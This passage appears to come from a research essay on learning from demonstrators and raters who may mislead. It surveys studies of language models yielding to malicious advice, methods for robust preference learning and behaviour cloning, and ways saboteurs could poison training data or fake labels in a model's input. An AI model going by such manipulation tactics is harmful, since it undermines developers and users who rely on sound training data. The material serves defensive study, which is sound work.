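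Models that could solve a puzzle alone also wrote longer reasoning when they resisted malicious advice, and generally shorter reasoning when they gave in to it. This fits the idea that vigilance takes effort, but the experiment does not show that forcing a model to reason for longer would protect it. The earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning increased trust in the other player is a reason to doubt that it would.

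The test covered only five models and ten small puzzles, and all five models now have successors. The separation between skill and vigilance is still a warning for developers, because an agent that does well on a task working alone may fail the same task when somebody advises it.

### Noticing a false number and believing it anyway

A learner can also be vigilant about the content of a message. Even if it cannot discover a speaker's motive, it may notice that the speaker's claims are impossible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes supported its claim with made-up statistics that its own study could not have produced.

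In one case, a survey of 2,400 customers reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. For a share of about 75%, the true margin would be about 1.7 points. When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They were worse at spotting more technical errors and almost always missed one type.

In the conversation, the models mostly failed to use what they could detect. Adding valid statistics to a description of the study's method increased the source's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that one of the impossible margins looked suspicious, but then planned an estimate of 52% to 55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the other sources' 82%.

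Telling the models what to check did not solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the source from 0 (the estimate follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows this source completely). A checklist naming the exact errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered reliance on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Two of the other models relied more on the impossible statistics after receiving the checklist. The models did better when they examined each source alone, so a developer could have a separate process do this and pass on only the results. But the models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the process would have to distinguish specific errors from general complaints.

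### Actions that would cost a liar

A dishonest person can make a claim as easily as an honest one, but some actions are a much greater sacrifice for a person who does not believe what he says. A learner has some reason to believe a person who says that a wild mushroom is safe, and much more reason if that person then eats it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a theory of cultural learning on this difference between words and actions. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, Henrich (2007) applied the theory to extreme cases such as animal sacrifice and martyrdom as well as to ordinary behaviour. In the version he published in 2009, he called such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

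In the kitchen, the robot's designers could ask anyone who recommends a firm grip to demonstrate it on a thin £20 glass of their own. An honest person who believes the glass has a 1% chance of breaking expects to lose 20p. The saboteur knows the glass will break, so he expects to lose £20. Because the expected loss depends on what the person believes, being willing to demonstrate the grip is evidence of sincerity, whereas a fixed £20 fee would cost both of them the same.

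If the saboteur would gain £1,000 from the destruction of the antique glass, he will gladly sacrifice a cheap one, though the broken glass would also reveal that the grip is bad. He would do better to bring a thick glass that looks thin, so that he only appears to risk breaking it. The designers should therefore supply the glass themselves and charge him if it breaks.

Even a genuine display shows only that the demonstrator is sincere. A canteen worker who has handled nothing but steel goblets would bet £20 on the firm grip and lose. Martyrs have died for beliefs that contradict one another, so some of them must have been wrong. Such displays therefore help a learner judge whether a source means well, but not whether the source is well informed.

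### The risk of assuming that someone is teaching

A learner can also go wrong by assuming too much goodwill in a demonstrator. A person who is trying to teach chooses informative actions, so a robot that recognises teaching can learn more from each one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too, by watching a person walk to a destination. A "literal" person only wants to arrive, and is equally likely to take either route if grass is allowed. A "pedagogic" person wants to teach the robot what is allowed, and always walks on the grass if it is.

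Suppose the robot starts with an even chance that grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A robot that expects literal behaviour calculates

P(grass is allowed) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that grass is definitely forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. If the person was only walking to work, the robot has mistaken an incidental choice of route for a rule.

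Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never better than the opposite one. They assume that the person and the robot share the same goal, that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching helps a literal-minded robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. The results then have a fixed order, from best to worst:

1. a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching
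2. a person who teaches and a robot that expects literal behaviour
3. a literal person and a robot that expects literal behaviour
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching

Each combination does at least as well as the next. The first can beat the second because the robot has the right expectation, the second can beat the third because teaching helps, and the third can beat the fourth because the robot again has the right expectation.

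They also tested the idea on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, any of which could be safe or dangerous, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose between. In half the conditions, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points.

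As the proof predicts, a robot that wrongly expected teaching did worse than one that wrongly expected literal behaviour. More surprisingly, the robot that expected literal behaviour did at least as well even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that expected literal behaviour hardly changed. This explains only some of the gap, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not improve its conclusions.

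The proof does not cover saboteurs, because they do not share the robot's goal. In the grass example, a saboteur who walked on the pavement could make the robot that expects teaching believe safe grass is forbidden, without breaking any rule or lying. The literal-minded robot would only become more doubtful about the grass. If he walked on forbidden grass, he would fool both robots, since both assume that nobody does this. Expecting literal behaviour therefore limits what a saboteur can achieve by omission, but it does not protect a robot from false demonstrations.

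### When can a manipulator stage unguarded behaviour?

If a learner trusts unguarded behaviour more than advice, a manipulator has a reason to fake unguarded behaviour. How easily he can do so depends on whether he knows when the learner is watching and on how much effort, risk or loss the faking involves.

In the competitive version of Watson and Morgan's game, a first player had nothing to gain by staging a wrong answer to fool a spying rival. Both players would have got the question wrong, so even a successful deception would have gained no lead. The saboteur in the kitchen has no such deterrent, because he wants glasses to break and somebody else pays for them. If he discovers that a hidden camera records the staff for 20 minutes at noon, he can grip glasses firmly throughout the recording and behave normally for the rest of the day.

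Recording at random and secret times makes this harder. Suppose the camera still records 20 minutes, but in short clips scattered over an eight-hour shift. If he fakes his behaviour for one hour, on average only an eighth of what the camera records of him will be false. To falsify all of it, he would have to mishandle glasses for the whole shift, and his colleagues would probably notice. The robot also needs to count how many people handle glasses a certain way, rather than how many clips show it, or he could outweigh his colleagues by handling the most glasses.

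The date of a text is some evidence about its motive, provided the developer has a copy from that time which nobody could have altered since. Someone who described a recipe online before language models existed had no reason to mislead one. Anyone who publishes today may know that developers will collect the text, and can write a diary entry or a casual forum post that is really meant for a future model.

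Wu and colleagues truthfully labelled each number in the prompt as advice or a spied answer, and the models gave the spied answers more weight. The experiments did not include false labels. A manipulator who can write to a model's input could present his advice as a leaked private message and might gain the extra trust. As with the words "verified source", the label would be more reliable if separate software added it.

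## What if honest demonstrators face a different problem from the learner's?

An honest, skilled demonstrator can still teach a learner the wrong thing. Suppose a kitchen robot has a single arm, on its left side, and eight in ten of the kitchen staff are right-handed. Right-handed people polish glasses standing to the left of the sink, where their right arm has room to move. The robot should stand on the right, as left-handed staff do. If it watches five random staff members and follows the majority, it will choose the wrong side 94% of the time. If it watches 25, that rises to more than 99.9%.

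Copying the most successful person hardly helps. If left-handed and right-handed staff break equally few glasses, the person with the best record is right-handed 80% of the time, or more often if the kitchen suits right-handers better. Asking about motives won't help either, because the demonstrators want the robot to do well. The problem is that they are unrepresentative, so the robot needs to identify which of them resemble it.

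### Why "same" should count for more than "different"

In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) modelled learners who can adjust how they copy. Each learner chooses between two behaviours, only one of which is right for it. It has its own rough impression of which one is right, and it sees how many demonstrators use each. It also receives a signal, correct with probability φ, of whether the demonstrators face the same problem. The demonstrators' best behaviour differs from the learner's with probability γ. Learners inherit assumptions about γ and φ instead of calculating anything, and natural selection favours assumptions that lead to good choices.

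Bayes' rule shows what good assumptions look like. After a signal of "same", the probability that the demonstrators really do face the same problem is

P(same) = (1 − γ)φ / ((1 − γ)φ + γ(1 − φ))

Suppose the robot learns from recordings made in other kitchens, three-quarters of which use the same glasses as its own (γ = 0.25). Each recording is labeled "same glasses" or "different glasses".

| Label is correct | Chance of same glasses after "same" | Chance of same glasses after "different" |
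|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| 70% of the time | 88% | 56% |
| 90% of the time | 96% | 25% |

The robot should trust a "same" label more than an equally accurate "different" label, because demonstrators were already likely to face the same problem as the robot. With labels that are right 70% of the time, it should follow the majority after "same" and largely ignore the demonstrators after "different". With labels that are right 90% of the time, it should do the opposite of the majority after "different", but with less confidence than it follows the majority after "same". Efferson and colleagues found this asymmetry in many of their simulations where learning alone was difficult. It disappeared when demonstrators were as likely to face a different problem as the same one. When demonstrators faced a different problem only 1% of the time, learners hardly adjusted, even to a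 signal that was right 90% of the time.

The signals in this model are wrong at random. A saboteur who wrote the labels would instead put "same glasses" on the recordings that could do the most damage, so a label that was usually right might be wrong on those recordings.

### How people use information about similarity

Efferson and colleagues then tested people, 70 as demonstrators and 76 as learners. Everyone chose between two urns of red and blue balls, and one colour earned money. Demonstrators learned which urn was better for them by drawing balls. Learners saw only the final choices of five demonstrators and were told whether the same colour paid for both groups. They followed the majority when the colour was the same and the minority when it was different, and did both equally well. This fits the model, because the two cases were equally common and the information was always true.

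A second experiment withheld that information from 87 new learners. Of the 44 who did not even know how often the colours matched, only four responded strongly to the demonstrators' choices, and the rest mostly ignored them. Behaviour cloning instead treats every demonstrator as facing the learner's problem unless a developer intervenes.

In real life, information about whether a demonstrator faces the same problem as the learner is often unreliable. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, recruited 302 people in Pune, India, and paid them according to their choices. The 66 demonstrators learned by trial and error which of two symbols earned more, and about 68% of their final choices were correct. The 236 learners saw those choices and a signal of whether the demonstrators had played the same version of the game.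 They also knew whether the signal was correct one, five or nine times in ten.

A signal that is correct one time in ten is as useful as one that is correct nine times in ten, because the learner can reverse it. The table shows how strongly learners responded to demonstrators' choices in the game where each person's earnings depended only on their own choice. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of choosing a symbol as the share of demonstrators choosing it goes from none to all, calculated from the researchers' estimates. Positive figures mean that learners followed the majority, and negative figures mean that they followed the minority.

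| Signal | Correct 1 time in 10 | Correct 5 times in 10 | Correct 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same game" | −1.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| "Different game" | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.9 |

People adjusted in the right direction in all four informative cases, but by far the most strongly when the demonstrators were reliably similar. They also chose the better symbol more often in this case than with the other informative signals. The results were much the same in a second game, in which players also had to coordinate with a partner.

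In the middle column, the "same" signal was right half the time, which made it worthless. Learners knew its error rate but still followed the majority. Nobody in the experiment was lying, but a saboteur could apparently gain learners' trust by claiming to be similar to them, even when they have no reason to believe the claim.

Knowing that a demonstrator is different also helps less when there are more than two options. Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a hunter choosing between a spear, a club and a net. Seeing fishermen use the net rules it out, but the hunter must still choose between the spear and the club.

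### Learning within groups

In a mixed population, the learner can ignore people who seem different and copy the others. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) simulated a population of two groups, each with its own best behaviour. Everyone carried a visible marker that matched their group more or less reliably. Individuals combined copying with their own error-prone trials, and they could evolve a tendency to avoid copying people with the other marker.

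Without that tendency, copying lost value as the two groups' best behaviours moved further apart, and did so fastest for the smaller group. Reliable markers made copying worthwhile again, but the smaller group still benefited less. If the smaller group makes up 20% of the population and each learner looks at five random people, a member who excludes outsiders has nobody left to copy 33% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a member of the larger group. This disadvantage shrinks if members of the smaller group can easily find one another.

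In some simulations where the markers were informative but imperfect, copying the most successful person left one group stuck at a poor solution. The other group was first to copy successful people who shared its marker, and its members soon found their best behaviour and had the highest payoffs in the whole population. Members of the slower group who copied success therefore mostly copied them, and adopted a behaviour that did not suit their own group. Even unreliable trial and error worked better, so the slower group stopped copying. A slight preference for copying its own members was too weak to overcome the noise in the markers, so the group could not escape by small steps.

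The faster group often gave up its preference for similar people, because a high payoff now identified its members better than the markers did. If the slower group caught up, payoffs no longer distinguished the two groups, and the faster group's copying collapsed. The lead could then alternate between the groups.

Something similar could happen in a fleet of robots, some with rigid grippers and some with soft ones. If the robots with rigid grippers master the job first, a shared performance ranking will lead the others to copy techniques that do not work with soft grippers. A designer could prevent this by ranking the two groups separately.

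Smaldino and Pérez Velilla did not simulate deception, but they suggest that it would strengthen the preference for similar people wherever a shared identity signals shared interests. They also warn that this preference can help misinformation spread and lead people to reject urgent information from outsiders. In an earlier model by Saunders (2023), copying similar people brought little benefit, but people in that model already interacted mostly with their own group, so the feedback they received was filtered.

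### When the system cannot see who is rating

Language models have the left-handed robot's problem in reverse. They serve many kinds of people, but the training data usually merges everyone's ratings without recording why they differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

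Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

Borda count of an answer = its average chance of beating another answer

This rule counts how many people prefer an answer and ignores how much it matters to them. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes. Information about the grant is worth 10 to each of them and nothing to anyone else, while advice on essays is worth 1 to everybody. The grant information is worth 2 on average, but 80% of raters prefer the essay advice, so the chatbot learns to give that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best possible average satisfaction by the average achieved, which gives 2 here. If the grant information were worth 100 to each low-income user, the ratio would be 20, but the raters' choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved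 that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Asking raters how much each answer is worth to them would solve this problem only if nobody exaggerated. Raters also have a reason to lie under a Borda count. A rater who wants answer A to beat answer B can claim to prefer even a useless answer to B, which lowers B's average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, which widens when raters disagree for hidden reasons. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method therefore detected the hidden context without any information about which criterion raters had used.

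The researchers then scored each answer by the low end of its range, so an answer had to do well under both standards. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, while the cautious version of one of their models did so 13% of the time. The cautious version was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers, with 66% accuracy compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

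A wide range shows that raters disagree, but not whether the dissenters are poor students, careless raters or saboteurs. Scoring by the low end also gives a small group something like a veto. This protects a minority that an answer would harm, but it could let a few saboteurs suppress a good answer.

### Who supplies the feedback, and what happens to minorities?

Outsiders know little about the people whose ratings shape the leading models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but exactly who these workers are remains an open question. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that developers of major models almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini, whose developers wrote that they considered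 diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data but did not make clear whether that included preference ratings.

Some public datasets are more open. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 paid raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Half of them completed 26 conversations or fewer, while the busiest completed 249, so counting each rating equally would give some people far more influence than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots that relies on votes from whoever volunteers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes correcting such bias by selecting or weighting raters to match the population.

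A pool of raters that matches the population may still not serve a small group well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes this kind of representative pool from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of relevant differences. If 1% of users are blind, a representative pool of 100 raters would include one blind person, and the other 99 would outvote that person on how to describe a picture.

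*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models mispredict minority raters even when they predict the majority well. The losses can also add up, since a user with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups.

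Methods for cleaning data can make this worse. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a way to find minority labels and weaken their influence on an image generator. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A comparison with a weight of 1 counts in full, and one with a weight of ½ has no effect. A comparison weighted below ½ counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. This makes sense if the rater clicked the wrong button. But the method relies on most comparisons being reliable, so it could count an honest minority's choices as evidence for the answers they rejected.

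Keeping every rating also has a drawback, because some contain little information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that people's inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's choice of filter can therefore change what a model learns about harm, even without any saboteurs.

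### Ten demonstrations that disagree

Suppose a hundred people each show the robot how to hand a guest a cup of hot tea. Ninety turn the handle to the guest's right and ten turn it to the left. The ten may have been serving left-handed guests, or they may be saboteurs who want guests to burn their fingers. Discarding the ten as outliers protects guests if they were saboteurs, but if they were honest, the robot won't learn how to serve left-handed guests.

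The robot sees ninety and ten under either explanation, so the numbers cannot change its estimate of which is true. If it thought beforehand there was a 70% chance the ten were honest, it should still think so afterwards. More demonstrations from the same mixture of people would not help.

Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, studied a numerical version of this problem. Each honest group's data clusters around its own average, and an adversary adds a share ε of false data. If ε is at least as large as the smallest group, the adversary can build false clusters that look exactly like real groups. No algorithm can then find every real group without also listing some false ones. With k real groups, the smallest of which makes up a share w of the data, the list must in the worst case contain at least

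k + ε/w

candidates. If there are two real groups, the smaller one supplies 10% of the data and saboteurs supply another 10%, the list needs three entries. If the smaller group supplies only 2%, it needs seven. Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm keeps the list close to this minimum when the groups are far enough apart, but choosing the real groups from the list requires some other kind of information.

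In the kitchen, the most useful extra information would be which hand each guest used. If the ten guests were left-handed and the ninety right-handed, the demonstrators all followed the same rule of turning the handle towards the guest's preferred hand. If the ten guests were right-handed, those ten demonstrations were mistakes or sabotage. The robot should get this information from its own camera, since a saboteur would claim that his guests were left-handed.

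### Group labels and separate models

Sometimes the relevant difference is in the raters. For example, two groups may honestly disagree about whether a joke is offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post. When one rater disagrees with the other two, that rater may have misread the post or may have a different standard, and three ratings are too few to tell which.

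*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses group labels to separate careless ratings from real differences. Its model assumes that each group has its own correct answer to each question. A rater gives their group's answer with a probability that depends on their reliability, and otherwise answers without regard to the question. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore still looks reliable.

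In simulations with 150 raters, the model's estimates of their reliability correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar method without group labels. With five ratings per question, the model found the correct answer 92% of the time for a group making up 30% of raters. For a group making up 10%, it would have required more than 15 ratings, partly because five random raters include nobody from that group 59% of the time. Recruiting members of each group for every question would therefore be more efficient than adding random raters.

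On real data, the method improved predictions of what different groups considered polite, but made no significant difference for what they considered offensive. Demographic labels help only if they reflect why people disagree.

The careless raters in these simulations answered at random, so the method could still treat saboteurs as a real group if they share a label and agree on their false answers.

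A developer could go further and train a separate model for each group. Saboteurs who pose as left-handed could then no longer affect right-handed guests, but they would have more influence over how the robot serves left-handed ones. Suppose the robot has 80 right-handed demonstrators, ten left-handed ones and ten saboteurs. The saboteurs make up 10% of all demonstrators, but if they all claim to be left-handed, they make up half of the group that teaches the robot to serve left-handed guests.

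Methods that favour the worst-off group create a similar opportunity. MaxMin-RLHF, introduced in 2024, looks for the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that raters can sometimes gain under this method by misreporting their preferences. A rater who pretends to be badly served by every policy but one could push the system towards that one.

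### Faking similarity

Once a learner trusts people who resemble it, a saboteur has a reason to fake the resemblance. Bellamy and colleagues describe how cooperative groups sometimes use painful or elaborate signs of membership, which outsiders find hard to copy. They add that a poor imitation can give an outsider away. If a group wears red, a person in slightly the wrong shade of red is probably pretending. A dishonest rater on a website has a much easier job, since they only have to choose "left-handed" from a menu.

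The designers could check old recordings, made before anyone asked about handedness, to see which hand he used to write or cut bread. They could also try the ten demonstrators' method, with cold tea, on a left-handed guest they had found themselves. If the guest takes the cup easily, the method suits left-handed people, even if some of the demonstrators lied about themselves.

Identity checks are less useful when the saboteur belongs to the group. A left-handed staff member can demonstrate a bad grip as easily as anyone else, and every label on the demonstration will be true.

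## How much protection comes from testing what was copied?

Serving cold tea to a left-handed guest tests the ten demonstrators' method without settling whether they were honest. Likewise, a grip meant for steel goblets breaks a wine glass whether the person who showed it was careless, used to other work or hoping for breakages. A learner can therefore catch any kind of misleading demonstrator by testing what it copies, if the failure shows up in the test and the test does no serious harm.

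### Rogers's paradox in numbers

In 1988, Alan Rogers showed that adding copiers to a population need not make it better off, a result now known as Rogers's paradox. *Model 18*, another chapter of the online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through a version of his model. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1 and gains another 1 by behaving correctly. People who learn for themselves find the correct behaviour half the time but lose 0.2 fitness by learning, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Copiers avoid that loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, the environment has a 10% chance of changing, which makes all the old behaviour wrong.

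The first copier has an expected fitness of 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, because half of the previous generation was right and what they did is still right 90% of the time. The copier's advantage shrinks as copying spreads and disappears when copiers make up 83% of the population. By then, only a third of people behave correctly on average, and a copier's fitness has fallen to 1 + 0.33 × 0.9, or 1.3. Less learning has raised the population's average fitness by 0.17, but more mistakes have lowered it by the same amount.

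An AI system that learns from everyone at once does not remove the paradox. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI system. Copying the AI system carried no penalty, and the system was right as often as the population had been in the previous round. It spread what people already knew without adding new knowledge. Average fitness settled at the level it would have reached if everyone had learned alone. This held even when copying people carried a larger penalty or was less reliable than copying the AI system.

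### Copying first and checking afterwards

Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed critical learning in 2007 as a solution to the paradox. Critical learners copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour fails. In the simulation in *Model 18*, they almost completely replaced the other two types. With the figures above, a population of only critical learners behaves correctly 91% of the time and has an average fitness of about 1.87.

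Neither model includes liars, but they are easy to add. Suppose a fixed share of demonstrators always show a wrong behaviour, and critical learners always notice when a copied behaviour fails.

| Saboteurs among demonstrators | Learners who end up right | Learners' average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 1.87 |
| 10% | 84% | 1.78 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.30 |

Even if every demonstrator lies, critical learners do as well as those who never copy. Majority copying offers no such protection. But the protection from critical learning depends on the generous assumptions that the learner knows at once whether a behaviour works, that checking takes no time or resources, and that a failed attempt does no damage.

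### Why copying won the tournament

A learner has less need to test what it copies when demonstrators have already discarded what does not work, as agents in the computer tournament did by performing the best behaviour they knew. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) report in *Why Copy Others?* that copying did poorly when they removed this benefit from the simulation. When they rewrote the winning strategy, one of 104 entries, to learn only through its own discoveries, it came last among the ten finalists.

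The benefit is large because the tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, in which most behaviours are worth little and a few are worth a lot. If the average behaviour is worth 1, the best of five randomly discovered behaviours is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, on average. Copying an agent that knows five behaviours therefore beats discovering one at random, even if the copier cannot see the payoff.

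A saboteur who knew five behaviours would perform the worst of them, worth 0.2 on average. Copying a random demonstrator would beat discovery until saboteurs made up about 62% of the population. But payoffs in the tournament could not fall below zero, so a bad behaviour wasted time but did no damage. If the saboteurs' behaviour had a payoff of −20 instead, copying without testing would stop being worthwhile once saboteurs exceeded about 6% of the population.

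The tournament would also have penalized saboteurs, because an agent that performed badly to mislead others would have lowered its own payoff and left fewer offspring. A saboteur avoids this penalty if he is paid to mislead the robot or handles glasses badly only while the camera is running. The argument for copying is therefore strongest when demonstrators bear the consequences of their actions, so it supports copying a cook who washes her own glasses every day more than an actor who handles someone else's for one video.

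Even with honest demonstrators, a population needs a source of new behaviour. In the tournament, copying errors provided some, because an agent that failed to copy what it saw acquired a random behaviour instead. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) reports that without these errors, populations that copied more had lower average fitness.

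The two best strategies in the tournament also gave less weight to old information. They estimated what a behaviour would now pay as

expected payoff = w(1 − p)^i + w_avg(1 − (1 − p)^i)

Here w is the behaviour's payoff when the agent last learned about it, i is the number of rounds since then, p is the chance that a payoff changes in any round, and w_avg is the average payoff of all behaviours. If p is 10% and w_avg is 1, a behaviour that paid 5 ten rounds ago now has an expected payoff of 2.4. Test results go out of date in the same way, so the robot should repeat its tests when the kitchen buys new glasses.

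### The price of caution

People often earn less than they could because they copy others too little. When they estimate a quantity and then see an adviser's estimate, they tend to stay too close to their own. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that this caution makes sense outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can be harmful.

A simple calculation supports the suggestion. Suppose a learner and an adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, but a share d of the advice consists of lies that shift the adviser's estimate by B times the usual error. The weight on advice that gives the lowest average squared error is

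best weight = 1 / (2 + dB²)

If advisers never lie, the best weight to give advice is one half. If one piece of advice in a hundred is a lie and B is 10, the best weight falls to one third. A learner who uses a weight of one third with an adviser who never lies has an average squared error 11% higher than with a weight of one half.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* also reports an experiment in which participants estimated dates with the help of two equally accurate computer-generated advisers. The researchers told them that one would always give its best advice and the other might sometimes mislead. Even when participants rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. This comparison involved only 15 people, but it suggests that a false warning can make people underuse good advice. A learner that can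 easily test advice has less reason to discount it.

### Machines that try things out

Some AI systems already copy first and test afterwards. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then played against versions of itself and adjusted its play based on who won. The rules of Go determined the winner, so no human demonstrator could misreport the result, and a lost game harmed nobody.

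The kitchen robot could try each demonstrated grip on cheap glasses and keep the grips that work. It could also judge each demonstrator by its own performance after learning from that person. These results are hard for a saboteur to fake, unlike payoffs that demonstrators report. They also show when an honestly demonstrated method does not suit the learner. A one-armed robot that tried both sides of the sink would soon discover that the right-handed majority's position was wrong for it.

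Short tests let some bad behaviour through by luck. A grip that breaks one glass in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without a break, so if the robot tests 100 such grips, about 12 will pass. A second round of 20 trials on those 12 would leave one or two. A developer who screens more demonstrations therefore needs to run more trials on those that pass.

Trial is also impossible where a single failure is unacceptable. A robot cannot learn to hold an irreplaceable antique by trial and error, because one error could break it. It can practise on replicas or in a simulator, but these may differ from the antique in ways that affect how it should be held.

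### Weighting demonstrations by likeness to a trusted set

For tasks that are too dangerous to learn by trial, a developer can verify a small number of demonstrations and use them to judge the rest. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, do this with a trusted set, a small body of demonstrations that somebody has checked independently. They train a network to tell trusted demonstrations from those in the main dataset. Each demonstration in the main dataset then receives the weight

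w = d / (1 − d)

where d is the network's estimate of the probability that the demonstration came from the trusted set. A demonstration with d = 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11. The method keeps all weights between 0.001 and 2, then trains the policy by behaviour cloning, so demonstrations with higher weights influence it more.

Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots, corrupting 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the demonstrations. They added noise to the actions or to the recorded situations, shuffled the order of events, or reversed the rewards. With noisy actions, a running robot trained with the method scored more than 10,000 at every level of corruption, while one trained with ordinary behaviour cloning fell to about 2,500. With noise in the recorded situations, a walking robot trained with the method scored between about 6,000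 and 6,500, while ordinary cloning fell from 6,500 to 4,500. Reversing the rewards was a weak test because behaviour cloning hardly uses them.

The result at 100% corruption is puzzling because the method uses the trusted set only to calculate weights, and no weighting can recover clean demonstrations from a dataset that contains none. The trusted set was also large, at 20% of the expert demonstrations, and the three rival methods did not use one. The experiments therefore do not show how much better the method is than training on the trusted set alone.

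Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri also proved a bound on the method's error that does not depend on the corrupted share α, as long as the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − α). A maximum of 2 meets this condition only up to 50% corruption. Raising it to 5 would cover up to 80%, but would make the network's mistakes count four times as much in the bound. The lower maximum may do little harm in practice, because cutting every clean demonstration's weight from 5 to 2 does not change their relative weights.

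None of these corruptions came from an adversary who tried to resemble the trusted set. A saboteur could handle mugs exactly as the trusted demonstrators do and mishandle only the antique at the end. Because the method gives the whole demonstration one weight, the correct handling of the mugs would raise the weight given to the bad ending. An honest demonstration of a new kind of glass might get a low weight because the trusted set contained nothing like it. Similarity to trusted data is useful evidence of quality, but it tends to favour familiar behaviour over correct behaviour.

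### When most of the data is false

Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant proved in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017) that a small trusted set can be useful even when saboteurs supply most of the other data. They assume that a certain share of the data is honest and that the honest data does not vary too widely. The rest can be anything, so the result covers deceit as well as error. Their method produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. As the honest share shrinks, the list gets longer and the best candidate may be less accurate.

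The method needs a list because saboteurs can again build false groups that look real. If 20 of 100 demonstrations are honest, the other 80 can form four false groups of 20, leaving the robot with five equally plausible ways to hold a glass.

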